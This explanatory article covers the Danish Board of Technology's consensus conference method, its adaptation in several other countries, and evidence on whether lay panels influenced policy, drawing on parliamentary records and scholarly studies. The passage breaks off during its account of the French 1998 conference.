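# The Danish consensus conference: its method, its spread abroad and its effect on policy

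## What is a consensus conference, and how does one run?

A consensus conference is a public meeting at which about fifteen ordinary citizens question experts on a disputed technology and then write a joint report for parliament and the public. The citizens are called the lay panel, the experts are called the expert panel, and the report is called the final document. The recommendations are not binding. The Danish Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), a public body that informs the Danish parliament and people about new technology, adapted the format from an expert meeting on medical practice that doctors also call a consensus conference. The Board held its first conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, and organisers in other countries began to copy the format in 1993.

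Danish-style consensus conferences are a form of technology assessment, which Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, describes as work meant to help a society understand the broad effects of science and technology and make better decisions about them. The argument for assessing a technology early is that people often notice its social effects only after it has become entrenched. One of Sclove's examples is American dependence on the private car. The US Congress set the precedent in 1972 when it created an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Until Congress closed the office in 1995, its analysts wrote long reports with advice from specialists and organised interest groups, but they never developed a way to include the informed views of ordinary people. Assessment in which citizens or affected groups help make the judgement is called participatory technology assessment.

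### Why Denmark set up the Board

*Nations at ease with radical knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) traces the Board to the 1980s, when Danes were arguing widely over biotechnology and information technology. The idea of a public body for such questions was a little older. An early bill in the Danish parliament (Folketinget), *Forslag til lov om et teknologiakademi*, provided for a "technology academy" from November 1981. Its sponsors argued that new technology now had a decisive influence on the structure of society.

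By 1985 members of parliament had put forward three proposals in a single session. The industry minister supported the main aim of a Social Democratic one, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om teknologivurdering* (1985). In the debate, the minister argued that both assessment and public information were necessary because technology was advancing quickly and affected people's lives, their work and the competitiveness of Danish firms. Parliament instead passed the bill that Lone Dybkjær of the Social Liberal Party had introduced that February, Folketinget's *Forslag til lov om et teknologinævn* (1985). The Board started on 1 January 1986 as an independent body with a permanent secretariat and 15 members appointed by various councils and organisations. Its initial term was only three years, according to the notes to a 1988 bill in Folketinget.

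A new act in 1995 required the Board to follow technological development, study its possibilities and consequences for society and the individual, carry out independent assessments, and pass the results to parliament, other decision-makers and the population in support of a *folkelig* debate on technology. (This list comes from the notes to the bill with which parliament later abolished the public Board.) *Folkelig* means something like "popular" or "of the people", and Horst and Irwin think the word explains a good deal. They connect it with N. F. S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest, poet and politician who held that ordinary people knew more about practical life than the learned did, and that a nation found its common good by talking together. From the late 1960s, Danish critics of science took up this line, arguing that experts were one-sided and that only laypeople could take the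 view of society as a whole. Horst and Irwin use Grundtvig as shorthand for many connected influences and do not treat him as the cause of the Board.

Lars Klüver of the Board made a more practical case in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (1998). He argued that laypeople who can make up their minds on their own terms do as good a job as an ethicist, and that their statements carry a political credibility that no single academic has.

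### The medical forerunner

In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health began holding consensus development conferences, at which experts judged the evidence on a medical technology. The Danish Medical Research Council and the Danish Hospital Institute brought the method to Denmark in 1983, and the first Danish conference covered the early detection of breast cancer.

Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark* describes how these meetings ran. A group of professionals, mainly doctors, presented about 15 papers on the first day. A separate questioning panel listened, met behind closed doors that evening to prepare questions, and put them to the experts for three or four hours the next morning. It then wrote its statement through the afternoon, evening and night. On the third morning the panel presented the text to the experts, who could have only factual errors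 corrected, and then released it to the press.

The Danish questioning panel already included some non-specialists (journalists, politicians and patients' representatives) alongside doctors and academics. In 1983 it went against the experts at the conference and declined to recommend general mammography screening, because it did not find evidence that screening worked.

The Board took over a procedure that already separated the people who testify from the people who question them and judge, but it gave the second role to citizens. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, calls this a radical amendment of the American model, intended to give policymakers a better understanding of the social context of new technologies and to stimulate informed public debate. Because the citizens were new to the subject, the organisers added two weekend seminars before the conference. They kept most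 of the rest of the procedure, including the closed writing session and the rule about factual errors.

### From the invitation to the final document

Preparation began with choosing a topic. Around 2002 the Board received well over a hundred suggestions a year from members of parliament, organisations, firms and private citizens. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, reports that the governors cut these to 20, had the staff write two pages on each, and then chose six or seven projects. One or two a year took the form of a consensus conference. The Board's *Consensus Conference*, a staff description of the method, calls for topics that matter to society at the time, need expert knowledge, have clear limits, and raise questions on which people's attitudes are still unsettled. Sclove suggests that a topic should be broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national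 environmental strategy.

The Board then appointed a planning committee of outside advisers who oversaw the project's balance. According to Blok's *Experts on public trial* (2007), it had six to eight professionals with expertise in different aspects of the issue. In Sclove's example, an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group sit with a project manager from the Board's staff.

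To find citizens, the Board advertised in newspapers or wrote to a random sample of the population. Sclove gives 2,000 invitations as the usual number, while the Board's own 2002 description gives 1,000 as an example. Typically, 100 to 200 people replied with a one-page letter about their background and their reasons for wanting to take part. The staff used the letters to choose a panel of 14 to 16, mixed by age, sex, education, occupation and place of residence, and left out people who already knew the subject well or had a particular interest in it. Homemakers, factory workers and refuse collectors have served alongside university graduates. The panel was roughly as varied as the Danish population, but it was not a random sample, because the staff had chosen its members from volunteers.

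Before the panel met, its members received a background paper that set out the issue and the positions people took on it. A science journalist often wrote the paper, and the planning committee had to approve it.

The panel spent its first preparatory weekend getting acquainted, discussing the paper and drafting questions. At the second weekend, it read further and refined the questions, which became the conference agenda and determined what kind of expert the Board had to find. A professional facilitator, who was not supposed to be an expert on the topic, helped the group work together. Staff described this person on the Board's website as the panel's lawyer, according to Wakamatsu (若松, 2009) in *DBT（デンマーク技術委員会）が用いる多様な参加型手法*, a Japanese survey of the Board's methods.

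Accounts differ on how much say the citizens had in choosing the experts. According to Blok and Hendriks, they chose from a list of candidates. Sclove writes that the Board assembled the expert panel to fit the citizens' questions and settled its membership after the second weekend. The Board's description, that the citizens "participate in choosing the experts", is compatible with both accounts. Besides natural scientists and engineers, the panel included specialists in ethics, law or economics and well-informed people from unions, industry and environmental groups.

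The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public, often in the parliament building (the 1995 conference on gene therapy took place in a Copenhagen theatre). On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answered questions they had received in advance, each speaking for 20 to 30 minutes, according to Sclove. That evening the lay panel withdrew to compare notes. The next morning it cross-examined the experts in public to fill gaps and press them on points where they had contradicted one another, and the audience could ask questions too. Blok compares the scene to a courtroom with a lay jury, except that a conference has room for many positions rather than two.

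After the experts left, the panel wrote its report. In the three-day version, the panel had a first draft by late evening, which the whole group discussed and smaller groups polished. The four-day version gave the panel another full day. The Board supplied secretaries and editing help, but the citizens controlled the content. They looked for wording that everyone could accept and could record any disagreements that remained. Researchers know little about what happened in these sessions. Blok, who studied the 2003 conference, found that the Board gave observers no access and that no records of the discussions existed.

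On the last day the panel presented the final document, typically 15 to 30 pages long, to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could clear up misunderstandings and correct factual errors, but they could not change the panel's opinions. The Board then sent members of parliament a report that combined the final document with the experts' written papers. It also publicised the results through leaflets, videos and local meetings. On biotechnology alone, it subsidised more than 600 local debates in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

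### Time, money and topics

According to Hendriks, a consensus conference takes six to eighteen months to prepare. The citizens gave eight days of their time over roughly three months.

Sclove estimated in 2010 that a European consensus conference cost $150,000 to $300,000. The figure for a typical one with 16 citizens was $290,000, or about $18,000 per person, compared with about $900 for each of the 4,000 participants in a one-day exercise on global warming that the Board coordinated in 38 countries in 2009. Per project, the conference cost less than an OTA study, which cost $700,000 to $1.4 million and usually took two years. Jorgensen's figure for the medical conferences was lower still, at around $50,000 in 1989, but it includes nothing for the panel, the planners and the experts, who all worked unpaid.

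Between 1987 and 2005 the Board held about two dozen conferences. The exact number depends on the list. Sclove's omits one on road pricing that the Board's includes, and it counts a 2005 event on genetically modified crops that Wakamatsu identifies as a citizens' jury, a related format in which the organisers set the questions and the citizens vote on the answers. Genetics was the most frequent subject, beginning with the 1987 conference and followed by conferences on transgenic animals, gene therapy and, in 2002, genetic testing. Other panels dealt with food irradiation, air pollution, the future of the private car, electronic identity cards, fishing, teleworking and electronic surveillance. In 2003 one panel examined a method of analysis, the use of environmental economics in policy, so economists explained and defended the assumptions of their discipline.

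### An example: mapping the human genome, 1989

In 1989 a lay panel of fifteen Danish citizens considered the mapping of the human genome, the complete set of human genes. The OTA had published an assessment of the same subject the year before, so Sclove could compare the panel's views with those of the American analysts.

The panel supported basic research in genetics and wanted more research on how heredity and environment interact and on the social consequences of science. It objected to the search for exotic technical cures while many proven ways of protecting health and improving working conditions went unused. It asked for a more "humanistic and interdisciplinary" research programme. It also wanted the public to have immediately understandable information about genetics, schools to teach more biology, religion, philosophy and social science, and the government to vigorously encourage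 public debate on the ethical questions.

The panel's most specific demand, backed by fourteen of its fifteen members, was for a law that would make it illegal in most circumstances to screen fetuses for conditions such as colour-blindness or left-handedness. Members feared that parents might one day seek an abortion on learning that a fetus had such a condition. The panel recalled the eugenic programmes of the 1930s, which it called "frightening", and worried that earlier and earlier diagnosis would encourage the view that everyone should aspire to be perfect.

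The OTA's analysts, by contrast, wrote in their executive summary that "the core issue" was how to divide resources so that genome research stayed in balance with other biomedical and biological research. The one chapter they devoted to social and ethical considerations was the shortest in the study, at 11 of 218 pages. By Sclove's reading, none of its substance appeared in the 15-page summary, the only part that members of Congress and their staff generally read. The Danish panel called for a public debate on genetic normality, while the analysts observed that cultural variation would always influence ideas of what is normal.

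Sclove concludes that the panel framed the social questions more broadly than the OTA study and took a firmer ethical position. The OTA study had substantially more technical detail and analytic depth, so it was more useful to a reader who wanted to know how genome mapping worked. Sclove doesn't claim that the panel's ethical analysis was more convincing, since that depends on the reader's values.

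Sclove advocates the method, and the comparison is part of a case for bringing it to the United States. Sclove initiated the first American adaptation of a consensus conference in 1997, and the 2010 report proposes an American network to run similar exercises. Sclove admits that the comparison involves subjective judgement, and argues that if it favours anyone, it favours the OTA, because the division that wrote the study was known inside the office for handling social and ethical issues well. But the comparison also puts the OTA at a disadvantage, because some of the office's limitations came from how Congress framed its tasks, as Sclove notes elsewhere in the report. Analysts who write for a legislature with research budgets to divide will probably write about dividing them, while citizens who are free to set their own questions will probably write about what worries them. Some of the contrast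 between the two texts, perhaps a large part of it, may come from these different assignments rather than from differences in how experts and laypeople think.

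## Where was the format copied, and what changed on the way?

The Netherlands held the first consensus conference outside Denmark in 1993, on the genetic modification of animals, and Britain followed a year later. *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) counted at least 19 foreign conferences in twelve countries by the end of 1999. *Local steps in an international career* (Seifert, 2006) lists 49 conferences worldwide by the end of 2002, 22 of them Danish. *The Japanese Adoption of Consensus Conference and its Problems* (Mikami, 2010) puts the total at about 80, in more than twenty countries, by mid-2010. Mikami thinks the true number was higher, because the American list behind this figure included only the first three of Japan's ten or so conferences.

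By Marris and Joly's count, twelve of the first 19 foreign conferences dealt with genetic technologies, and ten of those with genetically modified organisms in food and farming. The first conference was about genetics in nine of the twelve countries. The exceptions were Austria (ozone from car traffic), the United States (telecommunications) and Switzerland (electricity). Danish conferences covered a wider range of topics. Seifert puts the share of conferences on biotechnology at about 22 percent in Denmark and 58 percent abroad.

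### Conferences that came after the dispute

Marris and Joly explain this concentration by its timing. When the Danish Board of Technology chose gene technology in 1987, the field was at an early stage and many choices were still open. Farmers first grew genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, when American soya and maize began to arrive on the world market. By then, companies and regulators had already made the main decisions. Between 1996 and 1999, eight more countries held conferences on genetically modified food, often where there had been little public debate before. Marris and Joly conclude that governments adopted the format to get out of a conflict that their usual procedures could not settle. The French government, for example, announced its 1998 conference together with a decision to allow the cultivation of a modified maize.

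Marris and Joly acknowledge that the Danish conference of 1987 also followed a public debate, which campaign groups had started. So Denmark differed from its imitators more in how many choices were still open than in whether people were already arguing. The explanation also works best for conferences run by governments and for those about food. Many organisers abroad were museums, universities or non-profit groups, which often had quite different reasons for trying the method.

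### Britain, 1994 and 1999

In November 1994, 16 lay people met at Regent's College in London to discuss plant biotechnology. They included a road sweeper, an airline pilot, a retired engineer and a student preparing for school-leaving exams. The Science Museum and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, organised the meeting.

The organisers kept closely to the Danish procedure. Times Higher Education reported that the panel spent two weekends choosing seven questions, then debated them with experts for three days before the public and the press. The experts included Ed Dart of Zeneca Seeds, Sue Mayer of Greenpeace, and John Beringer of the committee that controlled the release of modified organisms. The panel then withdrew and wrote an eight-page report without outside help.

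Unlike the Board, the two organisers had no legal duty to advise parliament. The research council's chief executive, Tom Blundell, congratulated the panel and promised to take its conclusions into account in funding discussions. Anne Campbell, a Labour member of parliament, thought that parliament might learn something from the non-adversarial method. Neither response committed anyone to a decision.

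The timing doesn't fit Marris and Joly's pattern well either. In 1994 plant biotechnology had not yet attracted the media attention and public unease of later years, according to *Consensus conferences*, a unit of an Open University online course. The course describes the event as an experimental alternative to the "deficit model", the assumption that people distrust science because they know too little about it. Several critics nevertheless argued that the event favoured scientific expertise over other kinds of knowledge.

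A second British conference, in 1999, was about the disposal of nuclear waste. The country's first nuclear power station had opened more than forty years earlier, so here the citizens were certainly discussing the consequences of choices that others had already made.

### The United States, 1997 and 2008

The first American conference, in April 1997, was on telecommunications and the future of democracy. Sclove initiated it, and the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, paid part of the cost. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment two years earlier, so there was no obvious office to receive the panel's report. In a 1999 evaluation, the political scientist David Guston looked for effects on policy and on general thinking about the subject, and asked what the people involved had learned. He found no discernible effect on policy.

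By Sclove's count, American organisers had used European participatory methods at least 16 times by 2010, always through university groups or independent non-profit organisations. One of the larger projects, the National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008, put 74 people on panels in six states.

The money for the forum came from a federal nanotechnology programme. A 2003 law had called for research into the ethical, legal and social implications of nanotechnology, and the National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University to do some of it. Laurent, who observed part of the preparations, describes them in *Replicating participatory devices* (2009). Patrick Hamlett of North Carolina State University coordinated the forum, using an American version of the Danish format that he had developed. The organisers narrowed the topic to human enhancement, meaning technologies that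 improve human performance, because they thought a more specific subject would improve deliberation.

They also made several changes to the procedure:

- Six panels worked in parallel, with about a dozen people on each. Each panel met in person with a facilitator, but put its questions to the experts in online sessions.
- The background material included three scenarios of future technologies, such as a technique for enhancing the brain. Scientists had helped to write them, experts had checked them, and members of the public could comment on them through a wiki.
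- Each site recruited its own panel through newspaper advertisements and used statistical criteria such as sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation to keep it diverse. The Arizona organisers deliberately over-represented minorities. Advertisements did not bring in enough people, and at one site an organiser walked around the city handing out flyers.

The sites used different methods of facilitation. One facilitator did not let people introduce themselves at the start because she thought they would use the introductions to present their own agendas. This was an odd rule for a panel whose members are supposed to contribute their life experience, but it makes sense if the aim is to observe deliberation under good conditions. Research was a main purpose of the forum. Hamlett wanted to study "pathologies of deliberation", in which more powerful members steer a group's discussion, and told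 colleagues at a planning meeting that they would "get publications out of it".

The share of participants who believed that the benefits of enhancement technologies would exceed the risks fell from 82 percent before the discussions to 66 percent afterwards. Under the deficit model, it should have risen, since the participants had just read about the subject and questioned specialists. But they were volunteers reacting to one set of materials, and most were still optimistic at the end.

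### Japan from 1998

A Japanese scholar first described the method in print in Japan in 1993. Its advocates saw it as a possible remedy for a system in which officials and specialists made technical decisions among themselves. In *A Citizens' Conference on Gene Therapy in Japan*, Wakamatsu (1999) describes the first trial, in early 1998, as an experiment to find out whether the method was feasible in the country. A group of researchers organised it with money from a private foundation. The same group held a second conference in 1999, on the internet and the information society.

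Mikami reports that the organisers doubted beforehand that anyone would give up several weekends to talk about a complicated technical subject. They also wondered whether people with a reputation for being unused to debate could manage a Danish-style meeting. Recruiting was hard, because few people had heard of the method and the organisers were a private group. But the citizens who came argued energetically for long hours about a subject they had no direct stake in, and finished their reports.

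After these trials, the agriculture ministry paid for a conference on genetically modified crops in autumn 2000. A body affiliated with the ministry ran it and followed the Danish plan almost exactly, with two preparatory weekends and a three-day main conference. The conference drew 479 applicants. The same body held three more citizens' meetings on modified crops by 2003. Mikami credits the citizens' proposals with one direct result, the ministry's decision to monitor modified crops by growing them over a long period.

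Two other accounts put more weight on the friction. *Responding Public Demand for Assurance of Genetically Modified Crops* (Nishizawa and Renn, 2006) argues that the government saw the need to respond to a reluctant public but had trouble fitting a more open approach into its conventional risk assessment. It argues that this tension affected both how the conference was run and the policy that came out of it. *Citizen deliberations on science and technology and their social environments* (Nishizawa, 2005) concludes more generally that a procedure that works well in one society can conflict with the values of another.

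The prefecture of Hokkaido was the first in Japan to tie a conference to a policy decision. In 2005 it had passed the country's first ordinance regulating the outdoor cultivation of genetically modified crops. Research institutes had to notify the authorities, farmers needed a permit, and offenders faced fines or imprisonment. The ordinance took effect in January 2006 and was due for review three years later. The prefecture called a consensus conference partly to prepare for that review. It asked a committee of eight to organise the conference, with members from farming, consumer, research and business interests, a journalist, an official and two university researchers.

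Mikami, one of the researchers, also acted as facilitator, so *Challenges in the Practical Stage of Participatory Technology Assessment* (Mikami 2007) is an insider's account, though a fairly self-critical one. The committee chose 15 people from 89 applicants. The 15 met on five days between November 2006 and February 2007, questioned eight experts and wrote about ten pages. They agreed that nobody should begin commercial cultivation without the consent of Hokkaido's residents. They couldn't agree on whether cultivation was desirable in principle, and set out both positions side by side.

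Mikami defends this divided result, arguing that people who locate a disagreement precisely help policy even if they do not resolve it. The panel traced its disagreement to the broader question of how Hokkaido should develop as a food-producing region, and asked for a clear vision of the island's farming before anyone decided about the crops. The admitted faults were practical. The final meeting left only two days for the experts' answers and the writing, and the organisers published too little about the discussions.

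The panel's report went to a committee that advised the governor, and the prefecture eventually left the ordinance as it was. Mikami does not claim to know how far the conference affected that outcome. Keeping strict rules is compatible with what the panel asked for, but the prefecture might well have kept them without the conference.

Japanese organisers also altered the format. In 2005 they tried a version on brain death and organ transplants in which the citizens split into small groups to get more time with the experts. In 2008 organisers held a three-day "mini consensus conference" on nanotechnology in food, with ten citizens and five experts, because they lacked the resources for a full conference. They had to limit the range of issues, but the citizens still produced a report.

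### Austria, 2003

The Austrian conference kept the Danish steps but removed nearly all of the politics. A government advisory council on research sponsored it. The council wanted to improve public acceptance of science and had started an image campaign of 40 projects. A public relations agency with no experience of consensus conferences ran the conference, partly to gain know-how for what looked like a promising new market.

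The organisers considered nuclear energy, traffic congestion and stem cell research as topics but rejected them as too controversial. They chose genetic data, a subject with no public debate or pending decision. An expert from Austria's main technology assessment unit at first refused to take part in an exercise that belonged to an image campaign, but later joined the working group.

The agency invited 4,000 randomly selected people, received 105 applications and picked 12. The panel wanted compulsory psychological counselling for patients who receive a grave diagnosis, strict data protection, public support for independent research and a lower age limit for voluntary genetic tests. The chairman of parliament promised to pass the panel's text on to members, but Seifert found no mention of it in later parliamentary debates. The public broadcaster, a partner in the campaign, covered the event,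 but the daily newspapers printed only five articles. Seifert suggests that the citizens agreed so easily partly because the topic was uncontroversial, and that the drawback of this harmony was that hardly anyone else took an interest.

### Does the method depend on Danish culture?

Horst and Irwin offer a deeper reason why copies might disappoint. In the *folkelig* tradition, laypeople have a recognised standing as speakers for the common good. Danes also share a language and history, so a panel can draw on an existing sense of "we". Elsewhere, organisers might have to create that sense during the conference. Horst and Irwin warn against treating the consensus conference as a self-contained tool to be imported with as little attention to context as possible, though they do not say that it can't work abroad.

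The Japanese experience shows that the procedure can work without Danish citizens, which rules out the strong version of this argument. The organisers there had expected cultural problems but mostly did not find them in the conference sessions. British and Austrian citizens also questioned the experts and wrote their reports.

The argument is better at explaining what happens to a report afterwards. Seifert describes an Austrian political system in which officials, the large parties and the organisations of labour and capital were used to settling matters behind closed doors, and citizens had no recognised role as advisers. But the Austrian case doesn't separate the effects of culture from those of design, because a conference held as part of a publicity campaign, on a topic that nobody was about to decide, would probably have been ignored in Copenhagen too.

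Institutions may matter as much as culture. Norway, Switzerland and the Netherlands each had a permanent technology assessment office that took up the method, and together they held twelve of the 33 foreign conferences on Seifert's list up to 2005. Norway's five conferences fit either explanation because the country is culturally close to Denmark, but it is harder to attribute the Swiss and Dutch conferences to Grundtvig's influence.

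Danish culture did not reliably protect the Board either. In a New Year's speech in 2002, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked "state authorised arbiters of taste" and warned that a tyranny of experts threatened free *folkelig* debate. Three weeks later the government included the Board in a published list of expert bodies to close. The Board survived with a smaller budget. Horst and Irwin see in this the same anti-elitism that had given the Board its purpose, now directed at people who had become experts in deliberation. When they wrote, the Board had held no consensus conference since 2005 and was planning none.

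### What the name covers now

As the method spread, some organisers kept the name but dropped the parts that gave citizens control. *The Establishment of an Ethical Guideline for Genetic Testing Through Citizen Consensus* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes a Taiwanese "citizen consensus conference" held entirely online. Of its 100 participants, 40 had a background in health care, and a Danish organiser would probably have excluded them as too close to the subject. More than 90% of those who finished were between 21 and 30 years old. The researchers drafted ethical guidelines, had ten experts review them, and then asked the participants to rate each item for importance and feasibility in three rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The participants could discuss the subject by email, but they did not cross-examine experts in public or write the final text.

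A conference in California in November 2025 used the format to develop recommendations on remote surgery, in which the surgeon controls a robot from elsewhere, sometimes thousands of miles away. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) says the conference used the "Danish Model of Consensus" because input from non-experts can reduce expert bias. Five panels of specialists prepared 16 questions and 21 draft statements in advance, presented them, and voted on them after discussion with the audience. A jury of ten people without expertise in remote surgery watched, then met the writing committee to discuss, change or adopt each recommendation.

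Six of the ten jurors were surgeons. The others were an epidemiologist, a nursing administrator, a robotics engineer and a patient advocate. They set no questions and wrote no report of their own, so the event had little in common with a citizens' panel on gene technology. It looks more like the Danish medical conferences of the 1980s, where doctors sat on the questioning panel beside a few outsiders, although those panels wrote their own statements. The jury unanimously approved all 21 recommendations, including two that appear in the published results with 76 and 78 percent support from the specialists, below the organisers' 80 percent threshold for acceptance.

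## Did the conferences change policy?

The Board sent its lay panels' reports to parliament, which didn't have to act on them. Members might still change a law or a budget because of a report, or at least use it in a debate. People who read about the conference might start paying attention to the technology, and the experts and companies who faced the panel might learn about the public's concerns. These effects need different evidence, and it's much easier to show that a conference got attention than that it changed a law.

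Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, list the routes by which "mini-publics" influence ordinary politics. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen to reflect the variety of the population, who deliberate on a public question. The routes include informing public debate, showing politicians whether they could win support for a proposal, making a policy look more legitimate and, at one extreme, sharing in the decision. The government of British Columbia gave citizens such a share when it promised a referendum on whatever new voting system an assembly of 160 randomly chosen people recommended. It held the referendum in 2005, but the proposal failed. Danish lay panels never had a guarantee like that. Parliament and the parties were expected to respond to them, but no law required it.

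Some of the effects Goodin and Dryzek list were on companies. After a 1992 panel objected to redesigning animals to suit existing farming but supported genetic engineering for incurable diseases, the Danish firm Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research strategy and moved towards producing drugs in animals. At a 1999 Australian conference on modified food, Monsanto's representative patronised the citizens and met a hostile reaction. The company then changed how it communicated with the public. Goodin and Dryzek deliberately picked successes, so their examples show that such effects are possible but provide little evidence of how common they are.

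### The 1987 conference and the decision on animals

The best-known claim of a direct effect on policy concerns the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Levidow writes in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (2007) that parliament accepted a key recommendation of the lay panel by excluding animals from the national gene technology programme for 1987 to 1990. Goodin and Dryzek repeat this claim and also say that conferences in the late 1980s led parliament to limit the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, and to ban the irradiation of all food except dry spices. They add that nobody can prove a conference was decisive, since the government might have done the same anyway.

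For the animals, the parliamentary papers allow a closer check, and they weaken the claim.

The argument over gene technology was well under way before the panel met. In the mid-1980s the environmental group NOAH, the Danish affiliate of Friends of the Earth, called for a law on releasing modified organisms in a series of booklets. In the summer of 1986 parliament passed an act that prohibited releases unless the environment minister approved them "in special cases". According to The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release*, no other country had put such rules into an act of parliament. Levidow attributes the act to a "green" majority responding to public concern.

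That November the government proposed a 500-million-kroner biotechnology research programme. NOAH wrote to parliament's research committee on 10 March 1987 to ask for more ecological research. NOAH argued that animal breeding was among the fields that needed no extra public money, because industry was already investing in them. It also criticised growth hormone for cows and the cloning of cattle. The education minister, Bertel Haarder, replied that the letter was conceptually unclear and gave him no reason to change the proposal.

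The committee nevertheless went some way towards NOAH's position. In its report of 7 May, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), it ruled out funding for the genetic manipulation of humans and higher animals but still allowed funding for work on animal cells. Members of seven parties signed the report. They printed NOAH's letter as an appendix but did not mention a lay panel.

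Parliament held its final debate two weeks later, on 21 May, transcribed in Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987). Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, welcomed the exclusion without mentioning the panel. She recalled countless meetings around the country where the thought of "fantasy animals" had terrified people, and said the change came about partly because members had had time to discuss things. A member of the Socialist People's Party, who also didn't mention the panel, said nobody now needed to fear that the programme would produce fabulous beasts.

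Only one speaker cited the conference: Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists, who opposed the whole programme. She said the participants in the conference the Board had "just held" disagreed about gene technology but shared doubts about it, after hearing so many unanswered questions and so much confusion from researchers and industry. She wanted a public debate before the money was granted. Parliament adopted the programme by 103 votes to 6, without a separate vote on animals.

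Bruun Olesen didn't give a date for the conference. If it took place between 7 and 21 May, the panel can't have caused an exclusion that the committee had already put in writing. If it was earlier, committee members may have known what the citizens thought, but nothing in their report or in the majority's speeches suggests that it influenced them. Levidow notes that the Board timed the conference to coincide with the parliamentary debate. That was a sensible way to get a hearing, but it makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for an effect. The campaign by NOAH and the anxious public meetings explain the decision at least as well, and the panel probably only reinforced it.

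Levidow puts more weight on the public debate that followed. The government's original proposal, *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (Folketinget, 1986), only required information and assessment work to be coordinated with the Board and several other bodies. The final version put the Board in charge of the money, 3 million kroner for 1987 and 6 million for 1988. Environmentalists often spoke at the local debates that the Board subsidised, and NOAH organised ten public conferences of its own. Trade unions ran a government-funded programme with materials on questions such as whether modified crops would ease or worsen the problems of growing a single crop over large areas.

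Levidow argues that the consensus conference influenced regulation indirectly, through this wider debate. Parliament's environment committee questioned regulators closely, often with questions from environmental groups, and Danish officials then proposed that risk assessments across the European Union should cover the effects of modified crops on herbicide use and farming. This is a believable account of what the whole debate achieved, but it is weaker evidence of the conference's own effect, because the committee had already recommended the money for public information by 7 May, and the groups that kept up the pressure had been active before the panel existed.

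European law also limited what a later panel could achieve. In 1999 a Danish lay panel on genetically modified food asked for measures to keep "monopolistic companies" from controlling the products, and for ways to evaluate ethical questions. Levidow sees these demands as a challenge to the assumptions of EU legislation, but finds that the pressure for accountability mostly led to stricter regulation of physical and biological risks.

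### How much influence did Danish panels have in general?

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, looked for effects on parliament and public debate. He sent a postal survey to members of parliament, interviewed members in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to measure public awareness of the conferences. Joss concludes that citizen participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace their judgement. He also thinks participation is more likely to be effective where it connects with a strong and articulate civil society. The events of 1987 fit that second point well, since NOAH, the unions and the adult education movement could continue the argument after the conference ended.

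Horst and Irwin sound much more pessimistic. They quote the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who wrote in 2007 that the conferences had "directly influenced parliamentary decisions", and reply that it is very hard to find recommendations that went directly into public policy. They say politicians also usually disregarded the recommendations of the Danish Council of Ethics, an expert body set up in 1987 to advise on new health technologies, even when its members agreed with one another. This suggests that the panels lacked direct influence less because their members were laypeople than because of how parliament treats outside advice.

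The two studies mostly address different questions, so they don't conflict. A member of parliament can know about a conference, learn from it and quote it in committee without changing a vote, and a survey or interview can detect this. Horst and Irwin asked whether the text of a recommendation became policy. Joss's conclusion about helping elected institutions is much more modest than a claim that this happened regularly. Neither study can show how much a particular panel mattered. Politicians may misremember or flatter the process when asked about it, and Horst and Irwin based their judgement on their knowledge of Danish practice and did not go through the final documents one by one.

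The Danish Board of Technology's own statements are weak evidence that the conferences changed policy. Its report on the 1995 conference, *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, said that the lay group had contributed to the "upcoming decisions" in parliament. Parliament had not yet made those decisions, so nobody could have known this.

Horst and Irwin think direct influence is too narrow a test, and that the conferences mattered mainly because they acted out the *folkelig* ideal of Danish democracy. That may be true as a claim about political culture, but a government that pays for a conference to get advice on a technology could reasonably want more.

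### France, 1998

The French conference on genetically modified food is a useful test, because Marris and Joly interviewed people involved and recorded the government's position before and after the citizens reported.

The dispute began in 1994, when Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, applied through France to sell Bt176, an insect-resistant and herbicide-resistant maize, in the European Union. When environment ministers voted in June 1996, only France was in favour, with 13 countries against and one abstaining. The European Commission approved the maize anyway. In February 1997 the French government unexpectedly banned growing it in France, while allowing people to import, sell and eat it. The chairman of the expert committee that had supported the application resigned the next day.

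A coalition of the left and the Greens came to power that spring. In November 1997 it announced that farmers could grow the maize after all, and in the same press release promised a public debate that would follow the Danish model. It would approve no modified plants other than maize until the debate was over. Environmental and farmers' groups called the maize decision a *fait accompli*. Industry representatives also thought the timing damaged the debate, but kept this to themselves.

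The senior civil servants behind the idea saw the conference as a way out of an impasse. It gave the government a legitimate reason to delay decisions on other crops while the United States and the Commission pressed it to open the market. But the government feared that the Americans would not wait beyond July 1998, so the organisers had six months rather than the roughly twelve that the Danish Board considered necessary. The conference took place in June, during the football World Cup in France.

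The government gave the work to OPECST, a parliamentary office for technology assessment, and did not say what it would do with the citizens' advice. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a Socialist member of parliament, ran the conference alongside a broader inquiry in which he was already questioning experts. His steering committee consisted of seven academics, with no one from industry or campaign groups, and a marketing agency recruited the panel. Several environmental groups refused to take part.

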